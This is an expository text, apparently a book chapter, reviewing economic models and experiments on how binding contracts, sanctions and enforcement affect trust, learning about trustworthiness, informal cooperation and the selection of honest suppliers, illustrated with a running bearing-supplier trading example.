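Their result is strong evidence against signalled distrust as the main cause of harm when the request is fair. It doesn't overturn Fehr and Rockenbach's result for greedy requests, because Houser and colleagues had too few of these to study the role of intentions. *Performance consequences of automated workplace control* (Dorner and Fellner-Röhling, 2025) also cites contrary evidence from a work task, in which workers made more effort when their principal waived control than when a neutral third party waived it. Who decides seems to matter in some settings, but a buyer can't assume that a badly sized penalty becomes harmless when someone else imposes it.

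### Who asks for the guarantee

A trading platform could require the clause in every order. In the worked example, a supplier that receives an order then learns only that the buyer's confidence is above 37%, the minimum at which any buyer would order, and guesses that it is about 68%. At that level, the guilt from cheating is 5.5 and the penalty adds 1, for a total of 6.5, which is enough to make the supplier deliver. The same clause led to cheating when the buyer asked for it. Now trusting and distrustful buyers send identical contracts, so the supplier has no reason to see the clause as a sign of distrust.

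Kessler and Leider varied how a minimum transfer of 4 was imposed in a game like Falk and Kosfeld's. In one treatment, the principal imposed the minimum on the agent after both knew their roles. In another, one randomly chosen player decided whether to impose it before roles were drawn, so it might bind the player who had imposed it. In a third, it applied only if both players agreed to it before learning their roles. Agents reduced their effort in response to the minimum only in the first treatment. The minimum worked better when it could bind either player, and best when both had agreed to it.

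Other evidence on impersonal rules mostly agrees. *Hidden Costs of Control Under Aligned Monetary Incentives* found that such rules reduced the hidden costs even in a game where principal and agent had the same financial interests. Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer cite a survey by Harry Barkema in which managers worked fewer hours when their chief executive monitored them, but more when a parent company monitored them impersonally. The survey can't show that the monitoring caused the difference, since chief executives may most closely watch the managers they already doubt.

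Having an algorithm decide whether to impose control, instead of a person, can also remove some of the benefit. In Dorner and Fellner-Röhling's experiment, people moved sliders on a screen to earn money for themselves and a principal. Under control, they earned nothing for themselves unless they completed a minimum number of sliders. Control raised performance when the principal had chosen it, but not when an algorithm had. But workers controlled by a human principal were less likely to trust that principal with any money in a later game.

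A universal rule may still have harmful effects. The envelopes in Houser and colleagues' experiment were as impersonal as any rule, yet small fines still led many trustees to return nothing. If Sliwka's model is right, a rule might also lead suppliers to conclude that cheating is common in their trade, even if they learn nothing about their particular buyer. A buyer that trusts its supplier also can no longer show it by leaving the clause out.

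A rule may make a better first impression if the people it binds have voted on it, because they have had a say in it. Kessler and Leider cite an experiment by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer in which workers who could vote on a tax system became more productive over time than workers who had one imposed on them. In Kessler and Leider's own experiment, control worked best in the treatment with mutual agreement, which is closer to a contract than to a vote. Having a say may not be the only reason, since an agent who knows that the other player was willing to accept the minimum has some reason to think well of that player.

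When the supplier itself offers the guarantee, the buyer has not expressed any doubt, so the supplier has no reason to feel insulted. There is less direct evidence on such offers. In Malhotra and Murnighan's experiment, the players who would be bound chose the contract themselves, and trust fell when they later rejected it. This suggests that if a supplier volunteers a guarantee on one order but not on the next, the buyer may take the omission as a warning.

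## How binding contracts hide who is trustworthy

A contract can keep a buyer from learning whether a supplier is trustworthy, even when the supplier takes no offence at the guarantee and its manager would feel as guilty about cheating as before. If the penalty for cheating exceeds the gain, honest and dishonest suppliers both deliver, so the buyer can't tell them apart by their deliveries.

Psychologists who study attribution (how people explain one another's behaviour) have a general version of this argument. People give less weight to one cause of an action when they can see another that would have produced it, and more weight when the action was taken despite an obstacle (described in Chen, Pillutla and Yao, 2009, *Unintended Consequences of Cooperation Inducing and Maintaining Mechanisms in Public Goods Dilemmas*). A supplier therefore gets little credit for delivering under threat of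 damages, but a lot for delivering when the price of steel has just doubled and no court can force it to.

Robbins (2016) argues that constraints make people more confident in someone only to the extent that they attribute that person's good conduct to the situation. This confidence is assurance, so it disappears when the constraint is removed.

### Five deals with and without a contract

Suppose three in ten bearing suppliers are reliable and always deliver honestly. The others deliver honestly half the time when no contract binds them. A buyer deals with one supplier five times, and all five deliveries are honest.

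Out of 1,000 such suppliers, 300 are reliable, and all of them would finish five unsecured deals with a clean record. About 22 of the other 700 would also do so by luck. Reliable suppliers therefore hold 300 of the 322 clean records, and the chance that this supplier is reliable has risen from 30% to about 93%. But if a contract with a *t* of 7 had covered the five deals, all 1,000 suppliers would have clean records, and the chance that this one is reliable would still be 30%.

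| Honest deals so far | Chance that the supplier is reliable, unsecured deals | Chance that the supplier is reliable, enforced deals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 46% | 30% |
| 2 | 63% | 30% |
| 3 | 77% | 30% |
| 5 | 93% | 30% |

Suppose the final deal is not covered by a contract, and an unreliable supplier is sure to cheat because it expects no more orders. The buyer will order only if the chance of honest delivery is at least 40%. After five unsecured deals, it expects 9.3 from ordering, so it orders. After five enforced deals, it expects only 3, so it stays out and gets 4, even if its supplier is reliable. One honest unsecured deal would have been enough to persuade it to order.

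This can happen without any change in the supplier. It requires only a buyer that updates its beliefs, so it would also happen if buyer and supplier were both programs. The contract keeps the buyer's opinion of the supplier from rising but doesn't lower it. If lost learning were the whole problem, people should leave a contract about as trusting as they entered it.

Learning who is reliable also costs the buyer money. In each of the first five deals, it expects 6.5 from an unsecured order and 10 from an enforced one, so going without contracts costs it 17.5 in total. What it learns raises its expected payoff in the final deal from 4 to about 5.7. The final deal would have to be a little over ten times as large as the others for that gain to cover the loss. A buyer that always has contracts available loses little by never finding out who is reliable.

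However, a buyer that refuses unsecured deals will ask for another contract and learn nothing from that one either, so its ignorance can perpetuate itself. *The effect of feedback on support for a sanctioning system* (Mulder, van Dijk and colleagues, 2005) found a similar pattern in a social dilemma. People who already had a sanctioning system supported it strongly whatever feedback they received, and its presence made them more pessimistic about what the group could achieve. The researchers suggested that having a sanctioning system creates the need for one.

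### Taking contracts and sanctions away

Malhotra and Murnighan used an $8 game to test the attribution argument. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, they concluded that binding contracts had kept players from seeing each other's cooperation "as indicative of trustworthiness".

But lost learning alone can't explain why trusting choices fell to about 40% once the partner turned the contract down. A player who cares only about money should pass the $8 on if the chance of an even split is above one half. Most players without contracts passed it on at the start, when they knew nothing about their partner. Players who had just lost a contract knew at least as much, yet most of them kept the money. Suspicion of a partner who refuses a contract may not explain the whole fall either. According to *Do Reputation Systems Undermine Trust?*, Malhotra and Murnighan also found that contracts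 undermined cooperation when the players had not chosen them.

Non-binding contracts did better in their experiments. Cooperation was fairly high under them and held up afterwards. A partner who keeps a promise that nobody will enforce gives good evidence of their character, and the promise makes clear what they agreed to do. *Honesty and Informal Agreements* lists several other experiments in which people often made such agreements and kept them, although they would have gained by breaking them. *Are non-binding contracts really not worth the paper?* (2006) found more trade when contracts bound nobody than when they bound some of the players, the opposite of what standard game theory predicts.

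Mulder, van Daele and colleagues (2006), in *Undermining trust and cooperation*, applied the argument to groups. In three experiments, participants faced a social dilemma. Some started with a sanction on defecting, which the researchers then removed, while others never had one. Those who had experienced the sanction had less trust that fellow members would cooperate from inner motives. The sanction also reduced cooperation where trust had initially been high.

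But as Chen and colleagues point out, the participants never learned what anyone else had contributed. No one in either group could build up a record of the others' conduct, so the lack of one can't explain the difference in trust. Mulder and colleagues' own explanation is more likely. They suggest that a sanction can make people think others act out of self-interest. People infer this from the existence of the sanction, much as a supplier may infer distrust from a buyer's clause.

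Chen and colleagues ran two experiments in which people did see what others gave. Groups of four decided how much to put into a shared account, which doubled the money and split it equally. In the first experiment, with 160 students in Hong Kong, some groups played five rounds with either a fine for low contributions or a bonus for the highest, then five rounds with neither. The second, with 128 students in the United States, began with a stage without sanctions. Mizuno and Shimizu (2023) suspected that this opening stage mattered, because people who have seen others cooperate voluntarily have less reason to attribute later cooperation to the sanction. So they ran a similar game with 200 students in Japan that had a fine from the start.

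| Average contribution | Before sanctions | During sanctions | After sanctions | Groups never sanctioned, final stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, first experiment (out of 10) | no such stage | 5.55 | 3.86 | 5.34 |
| Chen and colleagues, second experiment (out of 10) | 4.45 | 6.04 | 3.07 | 3.03 |
| Mizuno and Shimizu (out of 20) | no such stage | 14.12 | 7.67 | 5.72 |

Only the first experiment left the sanctioned groups clearly worse off than groups that never had sanctions. In the Japanese experiment, the sanctioned groups gave somewhat more, though the difference could be due to chance. Mizuno and Shimizu note that their unsanctioned groups gave little anyway, which may have left less cooperation for sanctions to undermine.

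The evidence on trust is a little more consistent than the evidence on cooperation. In their second experiment, Chen and colleagues asked people how much they trusted the rest of their group. Average trust on a seven-point scale was 2.98 in groups under sanctions, 3.34 in groups with no intervention, and 3.72 in groups that received only an email appealing to their sense of duty to the team. The significant difference was between the sanctioned groups and the other two combined, so the email appeal may account for much of that difference.

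The reason given for lifting a sanction can also change what people expect of each other. *Maintaining cooperation through vertical communication of trust when removing sanctions* (Posten, Uğurlar and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with 2,823 people. In the four main experiments, people contributed on average 25% more after the sanction ended if the experimenters said they were ending it because they trusted most people to contribute. The message contained no evidence about anyone's conduct. Telling people that the experimenters did not trust them did no more harm than giving no reason, which suggests that people already expect the worst when a sanction ends.

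### Contracts compared with reputation systems

Like binding contracts, feedback scores give sellers a reason to behave well, but they leave buyers with some risk and a visible record. In *Do Reputation Systems Undermine Trust?*, Kuwabara compared feedback scores with binding contracts, using 101 students who played clients in an online market. Each round, a client had 10 points and could spend them on up to ten hours of service. Good service returned three points for each point spent, and poor service returned half a point. The sellers were programs that always gave good service.

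Clients spent eight rounds in one of four markets. The first had no enforcement. In the second, agents who gave poor service had a 90% chance of losing 10 points. In the third, clients kept the same agent throughout, and in the fourth, they could see agents' feedback scores. All the clients then had three rounds with new agents and no enforcement.

Clients under contract bought nearly all the hours they could, while those without enforcement bought 30% to 40%. After the move, the contract clients bought the fewest hours of any group. Clients who had used feedback scores bought about 1.6 hours more than those who had never had any protection. Staying with one agent did not significantly change clients' trust in new ones.

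The contract clients also bought less than the unprotected clients had in their first three rounds. As in Malhotra and Murnighan's game, trust fell below its starting point, so lost learning can't be the whole explanation. The updating argument doesn't explain the unprotected clients' behavior well either. They met one honest agent after another without becoming much more trusting, whereas the buyer in the five-deal example would have been nearly certain by then. They may have thought that one anonymous agent's behavior was a poor guide to the next agent's.

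Kuwabara argues that people also draw conclusions about themselves. Someone who hires a stranger under a contract has no reason to think "I am a trusting person", and the stranger who does the work has no reason to feel honest. None of the experiments measured these self-judgments directly.

Kuwabara repeated the experiment with only a 50% chance of the penalty, to test whether the contract clients had been alarmed by the move from almost complete safety to none. This change lowered trust under contracts to the level under feedback scores. Clients who had been under contracts still trusted less once enforcement stopped, and they agreed less with statements such as "most people are basically honest", averaging 4.10 out of 7 compared with 5.01. With the weaker penalty, an agent hired for six hours or more would on average have gained by giving poor service. Good service on a large order was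 therefore some evidence of good character, yet the contract clients remained less trusting.

The results for agents are weaker. When 83 students played agents, those who had previously worked under contracts gave slightly worse service than those who had never faced enforcement, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Those who had worked under the reputation system gave better service than agents who had never faced enforcement, but not significantly better than that group had given in its first three rounds. Kuwabara cautiously concludes that reputation systems may not make people more trustworthy than no enforcement does, but do limit the decline in trustworthiness afterwards.

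In a survey of eBay users, people with more positive feedback entrusted more money to a stranger, but only if they had first been asked about their score. Anything they had learned about themselves from their feedback affected their choices only when they had just thought about it.

Kuwabara also reports a contrary result. When Bohnet and Huck (2004) removed a reputation system, trust and trustworthiness fell to the level of people who had never had one. Their participants dealt with real partners, who seldom cooperated more than half the time, and saw only a partner's previous move. People may therefore learn to trust from a reputation system only if it works well, and a test using programs that never cheat is unusually favourable.

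### Contracts that leave something to learn

A buyer can learn from unsecured deals only if it is willing to make some. The buyer in the five-deal example is willing because even unreliable suppliers deliver half the time. If they always cheated, an order to an unknown supplier would bring 3 on average, so the buyer would not order and no supplier could build a record. In a model by Lisciandra, self-interested traders can likewise prevent a market from existing, and a legal system makes up for the missing trust.

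How much the buyer then learns depends on the size of *t*. With a *t* of 7, trade begins, but every supplier delivers, so the buyer can't tell which are reliable. With a *t* of 2, the buyer expects to gain 4.4 by ordering, so they order, but an unreliable supplier still earns more by cheating (14) than by delivering (10). The buyer can then tell from the first order which kind of supplier they have. Any *t* between about 1.4 and 6 has this effect, so the buyer can learn more from a contract that compensates them for being cheated but doesn't deter cheating. However, a small penalty may weaken the guilt that made some suppliers reliable.

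Even under full enforcement, how suppliers behave in matters the contract doesn't cover can show whether they are trustworthy. Suppose reliable suppliers always warn the buyer when their steel is running late, and the others do so half the time. One warning raises the chance that the supplier is reliable from 30% to 46%, which is enough for the buyer to agree to the final unsecured deal. But the buyer gets this evidence only if a delay occurs and the buyer can find out whether the supplier kept quiet about it. A contract that required early warning would remove this evidence along with the risk of not being warned.

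The size of this margin might help explain why the group experiments disagree. Members of the Japanese groups needed to give 10 points to avoid the fine and gave about 14, so they could see each other giving more than they had to. In Hong Kong, 5 points were enough to avoid the fine, and sanctioned groups gave an average of 5.55. That average includes the groups with a bonus, and the experiments differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

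A supplier's willingness to sign can also indicate whether it is reliable, but only if it could have got the order without signing. A reliable supplier then earns 10 either way, while one that plans to cheat gives up 6 by accepting a *t* of 7. If the buyer orders only under contract, a supplier that plans to cheat gets 10 by signing and 4 by refusing, so it signs too. It also signs once buyers start to treat refusal as a warning. Posten and colleagues cite several experiments in which people's votes for an institution signalled that they were cooperative. Those votes, too, can be informative only if people are free to vote the other way.

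Both sides can also turn down a contract. Zahedzadeh (2013) describes a 2009 trust game in which players could talk and then agree on a binding contract at modest cost. Most did not use one, which let each player see whether the other would keep an unenforced promise.

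## How enforceable contracts change what a broken relationship costs

The prospect of further orders can keep a supplier honest even if no court enforces the contract and the supplier has no moral objection to cheating. A court can still strengthen or weaken this incentive, because a supplier's loss from cheating depends on what it can earn afterwards, which the court can affect.

Cheating brings a single gain now. In every later round it costs the difference between what the relationship would have paid and the fallback, meaning what the supplier can earn once the relationship is over. Later rounds count for less, since the supplier would rather have money sooner and the dealings might end anyway. The discount factor *d* is the weight that the supplier places on the next round compared with the present one. If *d* is 0.6, a payment of 10 in the next round is worth 6 now, and 10 in the round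 after that is worth 3.6. All later rounds together have a weight of *d*/(1 − *d*), which is 1.5 in this case. The supplier stays honest if

gain from cheating once ≤ *d*/(1 − *d*) × (value of an honest round − value of the fallback)

In the trading game without a contract, a supplier that cheats gains 6 once but loses the buyer's orders, so it earns 4 instead of 10 in each later round. The supplier therefore has reason to stay honest only if 6 ≤ *d*/(1 − *d*) × 6, which means *d* must be at least 0.5. This matches the earlier result for an even chance of another round.

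### A second-best deal that courts can enforce

Now suppose courts begin to enforce contracts for bearings. A judge can check that the bearings meet a standard grade, but not that the supplier has matched them carefully to the bicycle maker's wheels. A contract for standard bearings is worth 8 a round to each side. The informal arrangement is still worth 10, and cheating on it still brings 16.

After a breach, the buyer can now refuse informal deals and sign a contract for standard bearings, instead of ending all purchases. The supplier's fallback rises from 4 to 8, so cheating costs it only 2 a round. Honesty now requires 6 ≤ *d*/(1 − *d*) × 2, so *d* must be at least 0.75.

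Two agents with a *d* of 0.6 could earn 10 each without courts. With courts, the buyer can work out that the supplier would cheat on an informal order, so it insists on the contract and each side earns 8. Neither agent thinks worse of the other, feels less guilt or cares less about the future than before. They have lost assurance rather than trust, and they could go back to earning 10 if the courts closed. In the Swiss experiments, by contrast, effort stayed low after the incentives ended.

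The damage depends on how good the enforceable deal is:

| Value of the fallback to each side | Lowest *d* that keeps informal deals honest | What each side earns if *d* is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (no courts) | 0.50 | 10 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 10 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 10 |
| 7 | 0.67 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.75 | 8 |
| 9 | 0.86 | 9 |

When the courts improve slightly, so that they can enforce a deal worth 7 instead of 6, each side's earnings fall from 10 to 7 a round. Further improvements raise earnings, but the pair gets back to 10 only when the courts can enforce everything that matters to them. More patient agents, with a *d* of 0.9, avoid this loss because they keep dealing informally in every row. Agents with a *d* of 0.4 could never deal informally, so a court that enforces the deal worth 8 doubles their earnings.

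The buyer could threaten never to deal with a cheat again, even under contract, to prevent the loss. But the buyer would lose 4 a round by carrying out that threat, so the supplier has little reason to believe it. The supplier might also find another buyer willing to sign. A court case could make that harder if the rest of the trade learns from the verdict who cheated and other buyers have plenty of suppliers to choose from. The fallback would then drop back towards 4, and the court would strengthen the informal penalty.

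### Contracts that reduce the gain from cheating

So far, the contract has been an alternative to the informal deal, but it can also cover part of that deal. Suppose every order, even an informal one, now comes with an enforceable hardness test. The supplier can still skimp on the fitting but can no longer use the cheapest steel, so the gain from cheating falls from 6 to 2. With the fallback still at 8, honesty requires 2 ≤ *d*/(1 − *d*) × 2. The threshold is 0.5 again, and agents with a *d* of 0.6 go back to earning 10 each.

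The threshold returns to its original value because the courts have cut both the gain from a breach and its cost per round by two-thirds. Enforcement makes informal honesty harder to sustain only if it reduces the cost of a breach by a larger proportion than the gain. Legal reforms will often reduce both, so we can't tell from better courts alone whether informal cooperation will rise or fall.

A contract can also help if the buyer enforces part of it only after a breach. Suppose the contract for standard bearings entitles the buyer to inspections that cost the supplier 2 a round. The buyer waives them as long as the supplier deals honestly, so an outsider might take the clause for a formality. After a breach, the buyer insists on the inspections, which lowers the supplier's fallback from 8 to 6. That is just low enough to keep a supplier with a *d* of 0.6 honest, even if the gain from cheating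 is still 6.

### Bonuses that depend on the firm's word

*Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1994) combines these effects in a general model of a firm and a worker. It shows that good enough explicit contracts can make every informal agreement unworkable, even one that would have produced the best possible result.

In their model, the firm is the party that might break its word. Both sides can see what the worker has contributed, but neither could prove it in court, so any bonus for it depends on the firm's honesty. The firm can also offer an enforceable bonus for something measurable. The measure is imperfect, because on some days effort raises the worker's real contribution but not the measure, and on others a little effort raises the measure a lot. The worker knows which kind of day it is and can take advantage of this. Sears, for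 example, tied its mechanics' pay to the profits from repairs that customers authorised, and mechanics misled customers into authorising unnecessary repairs.

The firm keeps its promise to pay an informal bonus *b* only if

*b* ≤ (yearly profit if it keeps its word − yearly profit if it breaks its word) / *r*

where *r* is the yearly rate at which it discounts the future. Since 1/*r* equals *d*/(1 − *d*), this is the same condition that keeps the supplier honest.

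Whether enforceable and informal bonuses are substitutes or complements depends on what the firm could do after breaking its word. If it could still make a profit using only the enforceable bonus, a more accurate measure makes that fallback more attractive. The worker then has less reason to believe the firm will pay a large informal bonus, so the two are substitutes. If the enforceable bonus could not support the business alone, the firm would close and earn nothing, however much the measure improved. A better measure then makes the relationship more profitable without improving the fallback. The firm has more to lose by breaking its word and can credibly promise a larger informal bonus, so the two are complements.

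The 1993 working-paper version includes an example with a discount rate of 8%. The example expresses distortion in the measure as a variance, which is zero for a perfect measure. Below a variance of about 0.9, the firm could not credibly promise any informal bonus. Between about 0.9 and 3.2, it could promise a larger informal bonus as the measure got worse. Above 3.2, the enforceable bonus was no longer profitable on its own, and the informal bonus shrank as the measure got worse.

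In the model, an enforceable measure can also lower the firm's profit. If a success by the worker is worth 1, the firm in this example makes a profit of about 0.056 a year by relying only on its word. With a measure whose variance is 0.9, it has to rely only on the enforceable bonus and makes about 0.024. With a perfect measure, it would make about 0.063. As in the trading game, the firm does worst when the contract is good enough to undermine the informal agreement but not to replace it.

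With a discount rate of 9%, an informal bonus could not work alone. For variances between 3.2 and 10.3, an enforceable bonus could not work alone either, but the two could work together. Baker and colleagues thought that Lincoln Electric, a maker of welding equipment, illustrated how one kind of pay can support the other. Workers there earned about half their pay from piece rates and half from a yearly bonus based on their supervisors' judgement. The piece rates helped make workers productive, so the firm had a lot to lose by cheating on the bonus. One successful company that fits the model is not a test of it, and evidence from a wider range of companies is less clear.

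Two of the model's assumptions matter a good deal here. The first is that after one breach, the worker never believes the firm's promises again. In practice, both sides could gain by making a fresh start, and a firm that expected this would lose little by breaking its word. Baker and colleagues deliberately left such renegotiation out. The second assumption is that explicit contracts work as well after a breach as before. Baker and colleagues recognised that these contracts might become less useful, since they often rest on informal understandings too, such as a promise not to cut the piece rate when workers speed up. The firm's fallback would then be worse than the model assumes, and better contracts would do less harm to informal agreements.

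Schmidt and Schnitzer (1995), in *The interaction of explicit and implicit contracts*, also found mixed effects. In their repeated model, making more of a worker's actions enforceable sometimes widened and sometimes narrowed the range of conduct the parties could sustain.

These calculations also assume that both sides know the fallback. In *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships* (2012), only the employer knows how well it could do elsewhere. An employer with the bargaining power wants to seem more dependent on the relationship than it is, so that the worker will believe promises of generous pay that the employer then breaks. In the trading game, better courts led the parties to switch to contracts without anyone breaking a promise. But if the buyer hadn't known that the supplier's fallback had improved, it might have kept placing informal orders, and the supplier would have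 cheated.

### Weak enforcement that looks like crowding out

Kvaløy and Olsen (2012), in *The Tenuous Relationship between Effort and Performance Pay*, modeled a one-time dealing in which an employer may not keep its promise. The employer promises a bonus, the worker does the job, and the employer then discovers whether it feels morally or socially bound to pay.

A worker's real incentive is the promised bonus multiplied by the chance of receiving it. If an employer promises 10 but pays only half the time, the promise is worth 5. In a workplace where employers keep 90% of their promises, a bonus of 8 is worth 7.2, so people work harder for the smaller bonus. Employers there may choose to promise less because they will usually have to pay. Better enforcement therefore goes with more effort and smaller bonuses in the written contract.

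A researcher who saw only the contracts would find that larger bonuses went with less effort, and might conclude that the bonuses had crowded out the workers' own motivation. Kvaløy and Olsen call this a "false crowding out effect", since nobody's motivation has changed. They derived it under particular conditions. When the worker dislikes risk, for example, the result holds only if effort responds strongly to incentives. They found a similar pattern when neither side minds risk but both have limited means. This is much less of a problem in laboratory experiments than in comparisons between real workplaces, because experimenters can control the chance of payment.

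### Enforcers who depend on the community

In a trade with many firms, a firm that cheats may face more than the loss of one customer. Other firms can stop cooperating, or they can leave punishment to specialists such as the police and courts. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2020), in *Sustaining Cooperation*, found that combining the two can weaken the total threat.

In their basic model, each producer can contribute to something that benefits everyone else in the group, including an enforcer. The enforcer can punish a producer that shirks, but only by giving up some of its own payoff. It does so because all the producers will stop contributing if it doesn't punish a shirker. The most it will give up to punish a shirker is therefore what the group's future cooperation is worth to it.

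Suppose the enforcer stands to gain 10 from future cooperation and will spend up to that much on punishment. If the shirker loses 2 for each unit spent, the shirker can expect to lose 20. Now suppose the producers also react to shirking by contributing less for a while, and the shirker and the enforcer each lose 3 as a result. The enforcer then has only 7 to gain from future cooperation and will spend no more than 7 on the punishment. The shirker loses 14 from the punishment and 3 from the lower contributions, or 17 in all, so adding the informal penalty has weakened the threat. If the shirker lost only 0.5 for each unit spent, the informal penalty would strengthen the threat by raising the total loss from 5 to 6.5.

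In the basic model, the best way to sustain cooperation depends on whether each unit spent on punishment does at least one unit of harm. If it always does, the group can sustain the most cooperation by having the enforcer punish a shirker once, with everyone then immediately cooperating as before. If enforcers are less effective, the other members should help punish the shirker. They can hold back their own contributions while the shirker makes amends by contributing in full, or they can exclude only the shirker if that is possible. If enforcers are very ineffective, the group does almost as well without them, relying only on its members' refusal to cooperate.

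In this model, specialised enforcement replaces informal punishment of ordinary shirkers, but it still depends on informal punishment of enforcers. If producers kept contributing however badly an enforcer behaved, the enforcer would have no reason to punish anyone. Formal and informal enforcement can therefore be substitutes in disciplining one group and complements in disciplining another.

The main results assume that everyone can see what everyone else has done. Acemoglu and Wolitzky extended them to several settings in which people see less, but also found an example in which punishing a shirker more than once works better. They looked for the arrangement that could support the most cooperation, and a real community may settle on a worse one. Specialist enforcers have a further advantage. When a community punishes by withdrawing cooperation, a single mistake can make cooperation collapse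 throughout the community. With an enforcer, a collapse requires both that a producer slips up and that the enforcer then fails to respond.

Informal leverage can also limit formal control. *Employment and Community*, a later paper by Acemoglu and Wolitzky, models managers who live among their workers and share in the community's benefits. The threat of losing those benefits can lead managers to monitor workers less closely and do them more favours.

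### Markets as a fallback

The fallback in the trading game was a fixed number, but in reality it often depends on how many other people have given up informal dealing. Kranton (1996) modelled this in *Reciprocal Exchange*, where people either trade favours with a known partner or buy and sell among strangers for money. Partners don't have to search for someone to trade with, but each can get only what the other produces. Strangers have access to more goods but must find a buyer or seller, which is easier when more people use the market.

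Each person who joins the market therefore improves the fallback for everyone still in a partnership. Partners become less willing to make sacrifices for each other, because losing a partner matters less. If the market grows large enough, partnerships can fail altogether. But they can survive beside a market of any size if people care enough about the future and a partner can supply most of what they need.

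In Kranton's model, newcomers choose whichever system served people better in the previous period, until everyone uses the same one. A version of the trading game shows how everyone can end up in the worse system. Suppose partners with a *d* of 0.6 earn 10 each from informal deals, and the market pays 4 plus 5 times the share of people who use it. Partners stay honest as long as the market pays no more than 6, which means no more than 40% of people use it. If half the people start in the market, informal deals fail, the rest join the market, and everyone earns 9. If a third start there, newcomers choose partnerships, and everyone eventually earns 10.

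A community can also get stuck with partnerships when the market would be better. If the market's payoff were 4 plus 8 times the share of people using it, the payoff would be 12 once everyone used it. But if only a fifth of people use the market at the start, its payoff is 5.6, so newcomers choose partnerships and the market disappears.

Kranton's model has no courts in its market, because strangers exchange goods for money on the spot and have no promises to enforce. The model is relevant to contracts because courts make it safer to deal with strangers. It assumes that someone who cheats a partner can enter the market without anyone there knowing. If traders there knew, the market would be a worse alternative for the cheat, and partnerships would be easier to sustain.

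Kranton's example of partnerships breaking down comes from John Yellen's account of the !Kung of southern Africa. They had shared meat from large kills and exchanged gifts over long periods. Their huts faced the middle of the camp and their hearths were outside, so neighbours could see what everyone had to eat. After the government of Botswana encouraged trade with them, families began to hoard goods. They moved their hearths indoors, and their huts no longer faced inwards. Kranton suggests that trade meant families had less to lose by no longer sharing, and that it also offered goods their partners could not supply. We can't separate these two causes using Yellen's account. Yellen thought the families may have wanted privacy partly because they were ashamed of not sharing. If so, the norm still influenced them somewhat, as it did the Ik who hunted alone.

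Diane Singerman's research found that people in Cairo relied on personal connections to find jobs, credit and subsidised goods such as soap, because these were hard to get otherwise. But every bar of soap that went to a friend left less for people without connections. A reform that made dealing with strangers only slightly safer might have changed very little there, since a person who gave up their connections would still have found the shelves empty.

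## How enforcement changes dispositions over time

In Kranton's model, newcomers join whichever system of exchange has recently brought better returns. People may pick up honesty or dishonesty in much the same way. New firms copy the suppliers that prosper, whether or not those suppliers are honest, and the other suppliers lose ground. This selection can change a whole trade even if no individual supplier changes. Habit works within one person, who keeps doing what is usually beneficial even in situations where it isn't. Through either process, a rule can continue to affect behavior after it is no longer in force.

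### When enforcement favours cheats

Bohnet and colleagues used their contract game to model how selection changes suppliers' preferences. Some suppliers care only about money, while others would feel so bad about breaking a contract that they never do it. The buyer knows which kind of supplier it faces before deciding whether to order. Whichever kind earns more then becomes more common. Bohnet and colleagues suggest that people gradually and unconsciously take on preferences that are successful and common around them, so the process doesn't have to involve genes. The suppliers could equally be programs whose owners keep the versions that earn most.

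Suppose buyers in the trading game can recognise cheats. If *t* is below 4, buyers refuse to order from cheats, so cheats earn 4 and honest suppliers earn 10. If *t* is between 4 and 6, buyers order even from known cheats, who earn 16 − *t*, more than the honest supplier's 10. If *t* is above 6, every supplier delivers and earns 10.

The table starts with 30% honest suppliers and lets each kind grow every year in proportion to its earnings.

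| Expected payment *t* | A buyer that meets a known cheat | Cheat earns | Honest supplier earns | Honest share after 4 years | Honest share after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | refuses to order | 4 | 10 | 94% | almost 100% |
| 5 | orders and gets cheated | 11 | 10 | 23% | 6% |
| 7 | orders and gets honest delivery | 10 | 10 | 30% | 30% |

More enforcement can either raise or lower honesty, depending on how much there already is. Middling enforcement does the most harm, because it protects buyers just enough that they stop caring whom they deal with. Honest suppliers then lose ground because they pass up profitable chances to cheat, even if penalties don't make anyone feel less guilty about cheating.

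A government with a *t* of 5 could improve outcomes by enforcing contracts either more or less. Raising *t* to 7 works at once, since even the cheats start to deliver. Cutting it to 2 takes longer. After twenty years at 5, only 6% of suppliers are honest, so after the cut buyers turn away the other 94%, and the average buyer and supplier together earn 8.7, down from about 16. The honest share recovers quickly, but the average pair takes four years to earn more than it did before the cut. Bohnet and colleagues see this delay as an argument for more law, though they point out that less law costs less to run.

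### How well buyers need to recognise cheats

Bohnet and colleagues acknowledge that perfect recognition is a strong assumption. In an appendix, they give the buyer only a noisy signal of the supplier's type. Honest suppliers still get more orders than cheats, but cheats make more from each order. If the signal is noisy enough, cheats earn more overall, and even weak enforcement crowds out honesty.

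In the trading game, suppose *t* is 2 and buyers order only from suppliers that pass a check, which correctly identifies 70% of honest suppliers and 70% of cheats. An honest supplier then passes 70% of the time and earns 8.2 on average, while a cheat passes 30% of the time and earns 7. Honest suppliers still earn more, and would do so with any check that is right more than 62.5% of the time.

But the honest share of the trade settles at around 44%. Above that level, even a supplier that fails the check is likely enough to be honest that the buyer should order anyway. Buyers then ignore the check, cheats earn 14 from every order, and honesty stops paying. If the check is right 90% of the time, the honest share settles at around 75% instead.

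If buyers can't tell suppliers apart at all, they order from everyone or from no one. With a *t* of 2, cheats earn 14 and honest suppliers earn 10 until the share of honest suppliers falls to 25%, after which buyers stop ordering.

### What happened in the laboratory

Bohnet and colleagues' experiment is closer to this last case than to their main model. The 154 participants at Berkeley and Harvard played nine rounds of the contract game. In five of the six sessions, first movers (in the buyer's position) met a new anonymous partner each round and knew nothing about that partner's past. After each round, everyone learned only how many contracts the first movers in the room had offered and how many the second movers had performed.

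If the first mover offered no contract, both players got 50 cents. If the second mover performed the contract, each got $1.50. If the second mover breached, chance determined whether the contract was enforced. If it was, the first mover got $1.50 and the second mover $1.20. If not, the first mover got 20 cents and the second mover $2.50. The probability of enforcement was 10%, 50% or 90% in the first three rounds, depending on the session, and 10% in the last six. With these payoffs, the model predicts that honesty will decline if the probability is between about 23% and 77%.

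At 50% enforcement, first movers offered nearly every possible contract, and second movers breached 53 out of 78. At 90%, second movers performed 36 out of 42. In the last six rounds, the performance rate among changing partners rose from 41% to 77%, although breaching would have earned second movers more on average. Of the 69 second movers in these sessions, 33 switched once, from breaching to performing, and only four switched in any other way.

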